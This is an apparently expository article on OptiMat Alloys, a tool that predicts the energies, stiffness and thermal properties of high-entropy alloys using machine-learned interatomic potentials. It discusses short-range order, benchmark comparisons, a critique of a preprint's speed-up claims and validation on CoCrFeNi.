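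The program then computes the relaxed block's formation energy, which is the alloy's energy minus the average energy of its pure metals in their most stable structures, weighted by each metal's share of the alloy. With the MACE potential, CoCrFeNi has a formation energy of 85 meV/atom, so the alloy has more energy than the separate metals. The entropy from mixing four metals in equal shares outweighs that difference only above about 710 kelvin, ignoring vibrations and magnetism. The database also stores a mixing energy, which compares the alloy with pure metals that have the same structure as the alloy.

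### Why the block keeps its shape

During relaxation the block can grow or shrink, but its angles and the ratios of its edges stay the same. Hu and Turlo fixed the shape because otherwise an FCC block might turn into an HCP one, and a user comparing a series of alloys would unknowingly be comparing different structures.

A BCC crystal becomes FCC if one edge of its cubes stretches to √2 (about 1.41) times the length of the other two. A block that has to stay cubic cannot change this way.

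The fixed shape can also hide an instability. Suppose a user requests an FCC alloy that would turn into BCC if its shape could change. The block stays cubic, the forces on the atoms vanish and the tool reports an ordinary-looking energy. The automatic check of the crystal pattern finds nothing wrong because the fixed shape has prevented the change. A warning may come later if the user asks for elastic properties, since the program then tests whether the crystal resists the stretching that would turn FCC into BCC. The vibration calculation also checks stability. Neither check runs if the user asks only for the energy or density.

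For HCP crystals, the constraint fixes the ratio c/a, which varies between real metals. Here a is the distance between neighbouring atoms in a layer, and c is the height of two layers. The program keeps c/a at √(8/3), or 1.633, the value for stacked perfect spheres. *General-Purpose Machine-Learned Potential for CrCoNi Alloys Enabling Large-Scale Atomistic Simulations* (Wu, Mäkinen and colleagues, 2026) lists measured lengths for cobalt of 2.51 and 4.08 Å, a ratio of about 1.625. Forcing cobalt to 1.633 raises its energy by only about a tenth of a meV/atom. Zinc has a ratio of 1.86, so the results for an alloy that resembled it would be badly wrong.

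Lebeda and colleagues used a looser constraint for their ceramic. They fixed the angles and kept two edges equal but let the third vary, so they could reproduce a known change from a cubic to an elongated crystal at roughly equal shares of lead and strontium. The settings in OptiMat Alloys would have kept the block cubic.

### From small deformations to stiffness

To compute stiffness, the program slightly deforms the relaxed block in different ways and records how much energy each deformation requires. It describes each deformation with a 3 × 3 table of numbers called the strain tensor. The three diagonal numbers represent stretching or squeezing along an axis, and the other six represent shear. The program takes the nine numbers in pairs, including each number paired with itself, which gives 45 pairs. It sets each number in a pair to plus or minus 1%, and the four combinations of signs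 for each pair give 180 deformations in total.

After each deformation, the atoms relax inside the deformed block, until the forces fall below 0.005 eV/Å or for at most 100 steps. This is important in a random alloy, where atoms with different neighbours shift by different amounts. Without this step, the alloy would seem too stiff. The program then fits the energies to

E(ε) = E₀ + (V₀/2) Σ C_ijkl ε_ij ε_kl

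where E₀ and V₀ are the energy and volume of the undeformed block, ε is the strain, and the C values are the elastic constants. A least-squares fit chooses the constants that minimise the total squared difference between the formula and the 180 computed energies.

Stretching CoCrFeNi by 1% along one cube edge adds only about 0.8 meV/atom, which is why the relaxation has to be so precise. The fixed shape can also leave some stress in the undeformed block, and the formula has no term for it. The effect of this stress largely cancels because every deformation has a counterpart with the opposite signs.

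A cubic crystal has three independent elastic constants. C₁₁ describes resistance to stretching along a cube edge, C₄₄ resistance to shearing along the cube faces, and C₁₂ how strongly a stretch in one direction is linked to stress in the others. For CoCrFeNi, the MACE potential gives 234, 135 and 143 gigapascals (GPa). The bulk modulus, the resistance to uniform squeezing, follows directly:

K = (C₁₁ + 2C₁₂)/3 = 173 GPa

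A single crystal's resistance to stretching depends strongly on direction. With these constants, its stiffness is about 126 GPa along a cube edge and 322 GPa along the cube's diagonal. An ordinary piece of metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, that point in all directions, so an engineer needs an average. The Voigt average assumes all grains deform equally and gives a shear modulus G of 99 GPa. The Reuss average assumes all grains carry the same stress and gives 76 GPa. The true value lies between these bounds, and the program uses their midpoint, the Voigt–Reuss–Hill average, which is about 87 GPa.

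Young's modulus E, the resistance to stretching, and Poisson's ratio ν, which describes how much a stretched bar thins, then follow from K and G:

E = 9KG/(3K + G)  and  ν = (3K − 2G)/(6K + 2G)

Hu and Turlo report K = 173 GPa and E = 225 GPa for this alloy. These values imply G = 3KE/(9K − E) = 116,775/1,332, or about 88 GPa, which matches the average above apart from rounding. Poisson's ratio is then about 0.28, so a bar stretched by 1% becomes about 0.28% thinner.

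The program also reports the Pugh ratio, K/G, which is 1.97 here. A value above 1.75 suggests that a metal is ductile, meaning it bends before it breaks. Pugh derived this rule from pure metals in 1954, so for a new alloy of six metals it is only a hint and can't replace a bending test.

### Adding heat

The calculations up to this point treat the atoms as motionless, ignoring even the small vibrations that remain at absolute zero. To calculate properties at higher temperatures, the program uses the quasi-harmonic approximation, which treats the atoms as if springs connected them. The program recalculates the springs' stiffness at several volumes because they soften as the crystal expands.

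There are 11 volumes, from 90% to 110% of the original in steps of 2%. At each one, the program relaxes the atoms, displaces them slightly and uses the resulting forces to work out the vibration frequencies. A vibration of angular frequency ω contributes

½ħω + kT ln(1 − e^(−ħω/kT))

to the free energy, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, k the Boltzmann constant and T the temperature. Adding up the vibrations gives F_vib, and the total free energy at each volume is F(V,T) = E_static(V) + F_vib(V,T). The program fits a smooth curve, the Vinet equation of state, through the 11 values and finds the volume with the lowest F + PV, where P is the pressure. At normal air pressure, PV is less than 0.01 meV/atom and hardly matters.

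As the temperature rises, softer vibrations lower the free energy more, so the minimum moves to a larger volume. That shift is the thermal expansion. The curvature at the minimum gives the bulk modulus at that temperature, and the heat capacity at constant pressure is

C_p = C_V + α²BVT

with C_V as the heat capacity at constant volume, α the expansion of the volume per kelvin, and B the bulk modulus. For CoCrFeNi at 300 kelvin, the second term adds about 3%.

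The program repeats this from 0 to 600 kelvin, a range that excludes the high-temperature uses that make many of these alloys interesting. The volumes it samples are also widely spaced compared with the expansion it has to measure. In the tungsten-rich BCC alloy, the lattice constant grows by 0.58% between the motionless state and room temperature. This increases the volume by about 1.7%, which is less than the step between neighbouring volumes, so the result depends on how well the curve fits.

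The formula for F leaves out the entropy of mixing. This doesn't affect comparisons between FCC and BCC versions of the same composition, because a random mixture has the same mixing entropy in both. The formula also has no term for how magnetism changes with temperature, which can affect these comparisons because magnetism can differ between structures.

### How long it takes

Hu and Turlo give these run times for a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics processor:

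| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Build and relax one block of about 500 atoms | 3–7 minutes |
| Elastic constants of one 500-atom block | 20–30 minutes more |
| Thermal properties of one 48-atom block | 4–6 minutes |
| Build and relax fifteen 54-atom blocks | about 2 minutes |
| Elastic constants of fifteen 54-atom blocks | about 80 minutes |
| Thermal properties of fifteen 54-atom blocks | about 120 minutes |

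The time needed to compute thermal properties grows quickly with the size of the block. A random arrangement has no symmetry that would let the program skip atoms, so it may have to displace each one up to six times, once in each direction along three axes. For 48 atoms and 11 volumes, this makes 3,168 force calculations, which take roughly a tenth of a second each. A 500-atom block would need 33,000.

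The last three rows of the table add up to about three and a half hours per alloy, so a hundred alloys would take about 15 days. That is slower than Hu and Turlo suggest when they conclude that hundreds of compositions are feasible "within days on a single GPU". Days are enough if the user skips the thermal properties or uses fewer than 15 arrangements. A user who needs only energies and densities could get through several hundred alloys overnight.

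### Short-range order

All these blocks imitate a perfectly random mixture, but real alloys aren't perfectly random. Some pairs of neighbouring atoms have a lower energy than others, so they occur more often than by chance, at least where the atoms can move enough to form these pairs. This tendency is called short-range order, and leaving it out is the main physical simplification in OptiMat Alloys. Hu and Turlo write that short-range order can shift elastic constants by 5–15%.

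This estimate comes from *Achieving DFT accuracy in short range ordering and stacking fault energy* by Nitol, Tamm and colleagues (2025), who trained a learned potential specifically for CoCrFeNi and the related alloy CoCrNi. To let order develop, they combined Monte Carlo steps with molecular dynamics. Each Monte Carlo step proposes swapping two atoms. The swap is accepted if the energy falls, and accepted with probability e^(−ΔE/kT) if the energy rises by ΔE. Between swaps, molecular dynamics lets the atoms move and adjust to their new neighbours. After running this at 300 kelvin on 4,000 atoms, they compared the stiffness of the ordered alloy with that of a random one. The shear and Young's moduli below follow from their constants and the averaging formulas above.

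| CoCrFeNi | Random (GPa) | Ordered (GPa) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁ | 214 | 246 | +15% |
| C₁₂ | 138 | 139 | +1% |
| C₄₄ | 136 | 149 | +10% |
| Bulk modulus | 164 | 175 | +7% |
| Shear modulus | 82 | 99 | +21% |
| Young's modulus | 211 | 250 | +19% |

The range of 5–15% understates the effect on Young's modulus, the number an engineer is most likely to ask for. Shear stiffness depends on the difference between C₁₁ and C₁₂, which grows from 76 to 107 GPa because only C₁₁ changes much. But a real sample probably has less order than this simulation, because the Monte Carlo swaps let atoms trade places freely at 300 kelvin. In a real alloy, atoms hardly move at that temperature and keep whatever order they had when the metal was hotter.

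Chromium atoms account for much of the order. Earlier DFT-based simulations that Nitol and colleagues cite give a Warren–Cowley parameter of 0.59 for chromium–chromium pairs at 500 kelvin. This means that a chromium atom has on average 1.2 chromium atoms among its 12 nearest neighbours, compared with 3 in a random mixture. Iron–iron pairs are also rarer than chance (0.54), while chromium–cobalt (−0.31) and nickel–iron (−0.27) pairs are more common.

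The potential developed by Nitol and colleagues seems to predict slightly more order than DFT for chromium–chromium pairs, although they conclude that it underestimates the order. They list a parameter of only 0.26 for the potential, against 0.59 from DFT, but the two values seem to be on different scales. In an alloy with equal shares, the four parameters of each metal have to add up to zero, because more neighbours of one kind mean fewer of another. The DFT values for chromium do (0.59 − 0.18 − 0.31 − 0.10 = 0), but those from the new potential add up to −0.45. The paper's formula uses a different denominator for pairs of the same metal, which makes their parameters a third of their usual size in a four-metal alloy. On the usual scale, the potential's value for chromium–chromium would be between 0.7 and 0.8.

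A different method gives similar results for the Cantor alloy, which also contains manganese. Chen, Rignanese and Hautier (2026), in *Short-range order in the CoCrFeMnNi high-entropy alloy from cluster expansion*, fitted an energy formula for pairs and triplets of atoms to about 3,200 DFT calculations. They then simulated 13,500 atoms while lowering the temperature from 1,800 to 10 kelvin. Chromium atoms again had few chromium neighbours, and the atoms began to order at about 1,430 kelvin. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as the real alloy's transition temperature, because the simulation ignores vibrations and treats magnetism only indirectly. Unlike in the CoCrFeNi simulations, iron clustered at low temperatures. The manganese or the change of method could explain this difference, but a single correction for short-range order is unlikely to work for every alloy.

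Experiments support the role of chromium. Chen and colleagues cite X-ray measurements of CoCrFeNi that showed traces of a pattern with chromium at the corners of the cubes and the other metals on the faces. A corner's nearest neighbours are all face sites, so no two chromium atoms touch in this pattern. OptiMat Alloys doesn't compute an alloy's strength, and Wu and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether the order strengthens CoCrNi or has a negligible effect.

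Averaging over 15 arrangements doesn't reveal this error, because all 15 imitate the same random mixture. The spread between them can be very small even when the average is off by 10% or more. In a future version, Hu and Turlo plan to add a hybrid Monte Carlo and molecular dynamics method, similar to the one Nitol and colleagues used. This method would be far slower than the present procedure. Nitol and colleagues ran five million steps, which would take about six days at a tenth of a second each, though a rougher estimate of the atomic ordering might need fewer.

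For well-studied alloys, the sqsgenerator library may already offer a faster option. It accepts nonzero targets for its Warren–Cowley parameters, so it could build a block with a known degree of order in the same time as a random one. For an alloy that nobody has made, the parameters would have to come from a simulation first. The swaps in that simulation depend on small energy differences. At 500 kelvin, the Monte Carlo method accepts a swap that raises the block's total energy by 43 meV about 37% of the time. If the learned potential is wrong by a similar amount, the simulated alloy will develop the wrong order.

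## The learned models that replace quantum calculations

Every step of a simulation in OptiMat Alloys requires the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and most steps also require the force on each atom. A learned potential supplies both, so its errors affect every property the program reports.

### From positions to energies and forces

The potential first turns a list of elements and positions into a graph. Each atom is a node, and a line connects any two atoms closer than a fixed cutoff. The latest versions of ORB, NequIP and MACE on Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard for learned potentials, use a cutoff of 6 Å. In an FCC alloy with a lattice constant of 3.54 Å, that connects each atom to 78 others.

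Each node begins with a set of numbers that depends only on its element, so all chromium atoms look the same at first. The network then updates these numbers in rounds, a method known as message passing. In each round it computes a "message" for every connected pair, adds up the messages that reach each atom, and revises that atom's numbers:

mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, rᵢⱼ)  and  hᵢ(new) = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Here hᵢ is atom i's numbers, rᵢⱼ is the vector from atom i to atom j, and M and U are small neural networks. After one round, a chromium atom's numbers depend on which metals surround it and how far away they are. After two rounds, they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours, up to 12 Å away.

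Another small network converts the final numbers of each atom into an energy Eᵢ, and the energy of the block is the sum:

E = Σ Eᵢ

Only the total energy has a physical meaning, and developers compare this total with DFT during training. Splitting it into atomic contributions lets a potential trained on small crystals handle a block of 2,048 atoms, because each atom's surroundings are still the same limited size. For large blocks, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, rather than to its cube as in conventional DFT.

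The force on an atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ. A computer can calculate all these slopes in one backward pass through the network. Some potentials instead predict the forces with a separate output, which saves memory, but those forces may not match the slope of the predicted energy. Atoms moved around a closed loop could then end up with more energy than they started with, which is physically impossible.

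This shortcut reduces accuracy most for vibrations, because they depend on tiny changes in the forces. Matbench Discovery tests how well a potential predicts the heat that vibrations carry through a crystal, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. All four direct-force models on the list score above 1.6, while most of those that use the slope score below 0.7. Yet one of the four, eqV2 M, identifies stable crystals better than ORB v3. ORB's score improved from 1.73 for a direct-force version 2 model to 0.21 for a version 3 model that uses the slope, although its developers also enlarged the training data. Hu and Turlo chose the slope version of ORB v3 for their alloy tests.

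### How ORB, MACE and NequIP differ

When a crystal is rotated, its energy should stay the same and the forces on its atoms should rotate with it. NequIP and MACE guarantee this by design, a property called equivariance. They describe each atom with vectors and more complex directional quantities as well as plain numbers, and the directional quantities rotate with the crystal. In MACE, a single message can also depend on several neighbours at once, so the network needs few rounds of messages to capture the shape of a group of atoms. ORB does not guarantee equivariance and has to learn the effect of rotation from examples.

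| | ORB v3 | MACE-OMAT-0 | NequIP-OAM-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of rotation | Learned | Built in | Built in |
| Elements covered by the family | 117 | 89 | 86 |
| Largest block that ran on a 16-gigabyte card | 2,916 atoms | 4,000 atoms | 500 atoms |
| Use in OptiMat Alloys | Default | Vibrations | Highest accuracy |

ORB's longer list of elements gives it little advantage for alloys, because nearly all of the extra elements are radioactive and metallurgists have no use for them. Memory matters more, because NequIP cannot handle the program's largest blocks on a 16-gigabyte card. NequIP also needs its own software environment, and passing data back and forth slows down the relaxation of larger blocks. The direct-force version of ORB fits 4,000 atoms and runs about as fast as the slope version, so on this card the slope version's more reliable forces use more memory but take almost no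 extra time.

### What the potentials learned from

Hu and Turlo name three collections of DFT results used to train the potentials. The largest, OMat24 from Meta, contains more than 100 million configurations, most of them crystals with atoms pushed out of place so that a network can learn the restoring forces. MPtrj holds 1.58 million snapshots from relaxations in the Materials Project. sAlex is a sample of roughly ten million configurations from Alexandria, another database of computed crystals. The combination of datasets varies between potentials, and MACE-OMAT-0 was trained on OMat24 alone.

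All three collections start from catalogues of ordered crystals. The network has therefore not been trained on whole random mixtures of six metals, and its predictions for them rely on atomic neighbourhoods that resemble those in simpler crystals.

The collections also share an approximation. DFT would be exact if physicists knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange–correlation energy, which comes from the way electrons avoid one another. They don't, so they use approximate formulas. For metals, all three collections use PBE (Perdew–Burke–Ernzerhof), which estimates this energy from the density of electrons at each point and how quickly it changes nearby. PBE makes crystals of some heavy metals, such as gold and platinum, slightly too large and too soft, and a potential that reproduced PBE perfectly would do the same.

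So when ORB, MACE and NequIP agree on an alloy, they may only be agreeing on what PBE would give. Hu and Turlo acknowledge that this limits their plan to estimate uncertainty by comparing potentials. Potentials can also share errors that don't come from PBE. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) tested 14 universal potentials on 1.45 million ordered metal crystals from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the potentials had trained on. They searched for crystals on which eight potentials agreed closely but differed from AFLOW by more than 300 meV/atom.

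Alexandria had data to check 3,794 of these crystals. It agreed with the potentials in 83% of cases, which suggests errors in AFLOW. In the other 643, it agreed with AFLOW, and the potentials were all wrong. About two thirds of those 643 crystals contained a heavy metal from the rows of the periodic table that include molybdenum and tungsten, compared with 28% of the crystals that the potentials got right. Such failures are rare in a set of more than a million crystals, but they occur with some of the metals that engineers want for high-temperature alloys.

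### Magnetism

Cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel are all magnetic in their pure form, and their atoms act like small magnets. The energy of an alloy depends on how strong these magnets are and whether neighbours point the same way or in opposite directions. ORB, MACE and NequIP don't take the strength or direction of these magnets as input. They assign one energy to each arrangement of atoms, based on whichever magnetic state the DFT calculations in the training data reached.

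DFT calculations sometimes find the wrong magnetic state. A run adjusts the electrons step by step from a starting guess, and it can settle in a nonmagnetic state even though a magnetic one has a lower energy. Among about 448,000 crystals that appear in both Alexandria and AFLOW, Hart and Pursley identified 426 with faulty energies in Alexandria. For 362 of them, AFLOW had a magnetic state and Alexandria had a nonmagnetic one. Almost all the faulty energies were too high, typically by about 400 meV/atom, which is several times the formation energy of CoCrFeNi. Since only about one crystal in a thousand was affected, these errors probably do little damage to a network that learns from millions of examples.

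None of the potentials that Hart and Pursley tested had a larger average error on magnetic crystals than on nonmagnetic ones. This is reassuring about how well the networks copy PBE, but AFLOW also uses PBE, so the comparison cannot detect PBE's own magnetic errors. The comparison also covers only ordered crystals at absolute zero. CoCrFeNi has no magnetic order at room temperature, so the magnetic moments of its atoms point in changing directions, a state that ordinary training calculations don't represent. Hu and Turlo suspect that magnetism explains why their three potentials disagree about this alloy's formation energy.

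Some newer potentials, including CHGNet and MatRIS, also learn magnetic moments during training, according to their listings on Matbench Discovery. CHGNet, from 2023, is near the bottom of the ranking, and the higher-ranked of the two MatRIS models is 14th, so learning magnetic moments doesn't guarantee a high score.

### Checking the speed test

Hu and Turlo report a "million-fold speedup" over DFT. They timed a single calculation of energy and forces for blocks of CoCrFeNi on a workstation graphics processor, using the learned potentials and VASP, a widely used DFT program. In their table and text, they give a time of about 0.10 milliseconds per calculation for the learned potentials, but this contradicts the speed-ups in the same table.

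| Atoms | Time with VASP | Reported speed-up | Implied time with ORB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.6 minutes | 7,000 | 0.10 seconds |
| 108 | 79.5 minutes | 48,000 | 0.10 seconds |
| 256 | 3.78 days (extrapolated) | 3.3 million | 0.10 seconds |

At 0.10 milliseconds, the speed-up for 32 atoms would be seven million-fold. The unit should almost certainly be seconds, and other run times in the preprint support this. Computing the stiffness of a 500-atom block takes 20–30 minutes and up to 18,000 force calculations, the maximum if every relaxation uses all its steps. Each calculation therefore takes at least 0.07 seconds. At 0.10 milliseconds each, all 18,000 would take about two seconds.

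The speed-ups themselves use the correct unit, but the largest is unreliable. VASP improves its solution in repeated cycles, and Hu and Turlo stopped it after 60, before it had reached their accuracy target. For 256 atoms, they completed only one cycle, which took 90.7 minutes, and multiplied that time by 60. A cycle for 108 atoms took about 1.3 minutes. With 2.4 times as many atoms, the usual cubic growth in computing time would make a cycle about 13 times as long, but the measured one was 68 times as long. The larger calculation may have run short of memory, or its first cycle may have been unusually slow. With cubic growth from 108 atoms, the speed-up for 256 atoms would be about 640,000.

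The preprint calls these ratios upper bounds because VASP had not finished, but an unfinished run makes them lower bounds, since a longer VASP run would make the ratios larger. However, the hardware makes the ratios larger than they would be on a computing cluster, where most researchers would run VASP. DFT needs high-precision arithmetic, which workstation graphics cards of this type perform at a small fraction of their normal speed.

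The measured speedup on this card is roughly 7,000-fold for 32 atoms and 48,000-fold for 108 atoms. A million-fold gain is plausible for larger blocks, but nobody measured it. The comparison also covers only one fixed arrangement of atoms. The calculation time of a tenth of a second is more useful to the user, because it means a relaxation with hundreds of steps can finish within minutes.

The time hardly depends on the size of the block. MACE takes 0.09 seconds for 32 atoms and 0.14 seconds for 4,000. Small blocks probably leave most of the graphics processor idle while the software does fixed preparatory work. If so, the program could save time by computing several small blocks at once, such as the 15 arrangements that Hu and Turlo usually average.

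### Accuracy in the developers' tests

Hu and Turlo compared one potential from each family with DFT and with measurements. The ranges below run from the best to the worst of the three potentials.

| Test | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pure elements against DFT (about 180 data points) | Lattice constant | Average error 0.09–0.12 Å |
| | Most stable structure | Correct in 79–89% |
| 28 alloys against DFT | Lattice constant | Average error at most 0.011 Å |
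| | Formation energy | Average error at most 14 meV/atom |
| 20 pure metals against experiment | Bulk modulus | Average error 16–25 GPa |
| | Thermal expansion | Average error 2.8–6.9 × 10⁻⁶ per kelvin |
| | Heat capacity | Average error 0.8–1.0 J/mol/K |

The test on 28 alloys comes closest to the program's purpose, though the set includes two-metal alloys and the main text doesn't say how many have four or more metals. A lattice error of 0.011 Å is about 0.3%, which is good enough for estimating density. An energy error of 14 meV/atom is small next to the formation energy of CoCrFeNi, 85 meV/atom with MACE, but it could change which of two crystal structures with similar energies appears more stable. The DFT calculations for these alloys also use PBE, so the test measures how well the potentials reproduce PBE results, not how well they describe real alloys.

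The lattice errors for pure elements are about ten times as large as those for alloys. The elemental test includes structures that the elements never adopt in nature, and Hu and Turlo mention notable deviations for MACE in the diamond structure. A few large errors could raise the average. The potentials also predict the wrong structure for between one in nine and one in five elements. Some elements have two structures with nearly equal energies, so a wrong prediction doesn't always mean a large error. But the same difficulty arises when a user asks whether FCC or HCP is more stable for an alloy.

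Only the comparison with experiment can reveal the errors of PBE, and that comparison includes no alloys. An error of 16–25 GPa would be 9–14% of the bulk modulus of CoCrFeNi. Thermal expansion is less reliable. Copper expands by about 16.5 × 10⁻⁶ per kelvin, and the average error is 17–42% of that. The error for heat capacity is only 3–4%, but heat capacity is easy to predict because most metals have nearly the same value per atom at room temperature.

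### What independent tests found

An energy error is hard to interpret without knowing how much two DFT calculations of the same crystal can differ. Hart and Pursley measured this difference by comparing databases. AFLOW and Alexandria differed by less than 5.8 meV/atom for half the metal crystals they share, but by 16.4 meV/atom on average, because a few crystals differed by much more. Hart and Pursley then compared each potential's formation energies with AFLOW's, excluding errors above 1,000 meV/atom from the averages.

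| Potential | Average error after relaxation (meV/atom) | Average error at AFLOW's atomic positions (meV/atom) | Share of "stable" predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| eqV2 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 91% |
| eSEN | 25.5 | 14.8 | 85% |
| SevenNet-MF | 28.2 | 19.4 | 81% |
| MACE-OMAT | 32.7 | 24.2 | 75% |
| Orb-v3 | 35.8 | 20.2 | 78% |
| CHGNet | 126.5 | 101.7 | 31% |

MACE-OMAT is the MACE potential that Hu and Turlo used in their alloy tests. NequIP-OAM-XL wasn't in the comparison, but SevenNet-MF has a similar design. The errors for MACE and ORB on the AFLOW set are more than twice the 14 meV/atom that Hu and Turlo found for their 28 alloys. The AFLOW set is harder because it contains many unlikely combinations of metals and structures, and the potentials' errors grow for crystals that are far from stable. Random alloys are often less stable than the best ordered alternatives, so the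 true error for a new alloy could be closer to the AFLOW figure than the test on 28 alloys suggests.

Nearly half of ORB's error arose during relaxation, when the atoms and the cell moved away from the DFT geometry. OptiMat Alloys limits this movement by keeping the cell's shape fixed, though the atoms can still move and the volume can still change.

The same study tested whether potentials can rank different crystal structures of one composition, which is close to what OptiMat Alloys does when it compares FCC with BCC. The rankings broadly matched DFT, but the best potential identified the lowest-energy structure in only 59% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 8% of cases, with typically 25 candidates to choose from. Comparing two or three structures is easier, as long as their energies are well separated.

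Hart and Pursley compared the potentials' stiffness predictions with AFLOW's for about 3,500 compounds. The potentials tracked AFLOW's bulk moduli well but seemed worse at shear moduli. Much of that gap came from AFLOW, which had added a correction for strongly interacting electrons in 78% of the compounds. In the remaining compounds, ORB v3's shear moduli were typically within 3% of AFLOW's, while the older CHGNet gave about half the correct value. However, none of those remaining compounds contained any of 28 metals, almost certainly including cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel. ORB's good result therefore may not apply to CoCrFeNi, and Hu and Turlo found that ORB's elastic constants for that alloy were too low.

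These crystals are ordered. There is less evidence on disordered alloys, and it is more mixed. In *Machine learning potentials for modeling alloys across compositions*, Sheriff, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested universal potentials on random FCC mixtures of chromium, cobalt and nickel. The error of MatterSim, another universal potential, reached 4,500 meV/atom at some compositions and was about a hundred times smaller at others. Versions of ORB and MACE had similar average errors.

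Errors as large as 4,500 meV more likely come from a mismatch in the zero point of energy than from inaccurate potentials. A potential that was really that far off could hardly give the right lattice constants, since 4,500 meV is about the energy needed to pull an atom out of the metal. The zero point differs between DFT set-ups and shifts the total energy by a fixed amount for each element. Sheriff and colleagues define the error as the difference between predicted and DFT energies, which would include such a shift. The shift would cancel out in a formation energy.

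Their results on smaller energy differences are more useful here. They trained potentials for specific groups of metals on arrangements chosen to cover as many different atomic neighbourhoods as possible. On alloys with strong short-range order, these potentials were up to 5 meV/atom more accurate than potentials trained on random arrangements. Short-range order typically changes the energy by about 10 meV/atom, less than the 14 meV/atom error in Hu and Turlo's alloy test. Part of that error would cancel in a comparison between two arrangements of the same alloy, but nobody has shown that enough cancels for the short-range-order feature Hu and Turlo plan.

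A potential made for one alloy system is thus the safer choice for small energy differences, but it takes much more work. Sheriff and colleagues note that generating training data the established way often takes more than 100,000 processor hours for a single composition. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT*, are more optimistic about universal potentials for defects in metals and for random alloys.

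### Whether newer potentials are better

Newer potentials have overtaken all three families on the Matbench Discovery benchmark. Its main test is to predict which of about 257,000 crystals are stable, meaning that they have no tendency to decompose into other crystals. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), who created the benchmark, stress that a small energy error doesn't guarantee correct classifications. Many candidates lie close to the line between stable and unstable, where an error of a few dozen meV/atom can make an unstable crystal appear stable. The overall score combines this test with tests of vibrations and geometry.

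| Potential | Rank among 49 | Overall score | Stability energy error (meV/atom) | Vibration error (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 1 | 0.913 | 17 | 0.08 |
| NequIP-OAM-XL | 13 | 0.886 | 20 | 0.13 |
| ORB v3 | 19 | 0.861 | 24 | 0.21 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 25 | 0.795 | 28 | 0.41 |

MACE-OMAT-0 isn't on the list, and MACE-MPA-0 is a close relative trained on different data. The lead changes quickly. EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) reported in February that PET-OAM-XL ranked first, but it is now eighth. By May, DPA4 was on top. According to DeepModeling's *DPA4 Tops Matbench Discovery* (2026), training it took about one day on a single consumer graphics card, whereas the earlier leader eSEN needed more than 300 processor days.

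Replacing NequIP with the current leader would reduce the average energy error by 3 meV/atom, less than the typical difference between two DFT databases. Users of ORB, the default, could get a similar improvement by switching to NequIP, which is already in the program, if their blocks are small enough. The vibration scores suggest a larger gain for thermal properties, but the test uses ordered compounds of two elements, mostly non-metals, and may be a poor guide to random alloys.

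High scores also partly reflect how closely a model follows the conventions of its training data. Hart and Pursley point out that the leaderboard's reference energies come from the same DFT set-up as the Materials Project data that many models were trained on. In *MLIP Arena*, Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that let training data leak into the test or depend on a single DFT reference.

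A better score on this leaderboard doesn't mean that a potential corrects PBE's errors, because scores are measured against PBE results. Training data from other approximations could help. *MP-ALOE* (Kuner, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) provides nearly a million calculations for 89 elements, made with a newer formula called r²SCAN. A potential trained on these would give OptiMat Alloys a more independent check than another PBE potential would. For alloys of cobalt, iron and nickel, its results wouldn't necessarily be closer to experiment, since r²SCAN tends to overestimate the magnetism of these metals.

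## Tests on a known alloy and on six-metal films

Hu and Turlo first tested the whole program on CoCrFeNi, an alloy that many laboratories have made and measured. They then tested it on two six-metal alloys from a thin film. Existing databases held no calculations for either of these two alloys.

### Three checks on a result

OptiMat Alloys offers three ways to estimate the error in a stiffness value. A metallurgist can do little with a value of 173 GPa without knowing whether the error is 2 GPa or 40 GPa.

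The user can repeat a calculation with another learned potential. A tool loads the relaxed atoms from the database, relaxes them again with the new potential and lists the changes in energy, density and crystal pattern. Both calculations start from the same arrangement of atoms, so any difference comes from the potentials.

The user can also build the same alloy several times. Each run of the construction tool places the metals on different sites, so the standard deviation of the results shows how much the placement matters. Finally, the user can enlarge the block from about 48 atoms to 500 or 2,048 and see whether the average changes. The spread between arrangements should shrink with the square root of the number of atoms, which makes it about 3.2 times smaller at 500 atoms than at 48.

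Hu and Turlo expect these statistics to build up through routine use. But the system prompt requires the agent to search the database before it calculates, so a user who asks the same question twice should get the stored answer. The statistics grow only if someone requests new arrangements or a second potential.

### Results for CoCrFeNi

Hu and Turlo built 15 arrangements of FCC CoCrFeNi at each size and ran calculations on them with one potential from each family. NequIP ran out of memory above 500 atoms, and its elastic constants at 500 atoms come from only three arrangements. The main results table omits the 2,048-atom blocks. In the table below, the first five rows are for 500 atoms and the last three are for 48 atoms at 300 kelvin.

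| Property | MACE | NequIP | ORB | DFT | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice constant (Å) | 3.531 | 3.547 | 3.539 | 3.544 | – |
| Formation energy (meV/atom) | 85 | 68 | 70 | 78 | – |
| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 173 | 183 | 144 | 172 or 209 | – |
| Shear constant C₄₄ (GPa) | 135 | 132 | 113 | 109 or 146 | – |
| Young's modulus (GPa) | 225 | 218 | 179 | 195 or 225 | 172 and 208 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 8.37 | 8.28 | 8.37 | – | 8.20 |
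| Thermal expansion (10⁻⁶ per kelvin) | 15.2 | 12.8 | 14.9 | – | 14.5 |
| Heat capacity (J/g/K) | 0.424 | 0.423 | 0.422 | – | 0.45 |

The choice of potential affects the results far more than the placement of the atoms does. At 500 atoms, rearranging the metals changes the formation energy by about 1 meV/atom and the bulk modulus by about 1 GPa. Across the three potentials, the formation energy ranges from 68 to 85 meV/atom and the bulk modulus from 144 to 183 GPa.

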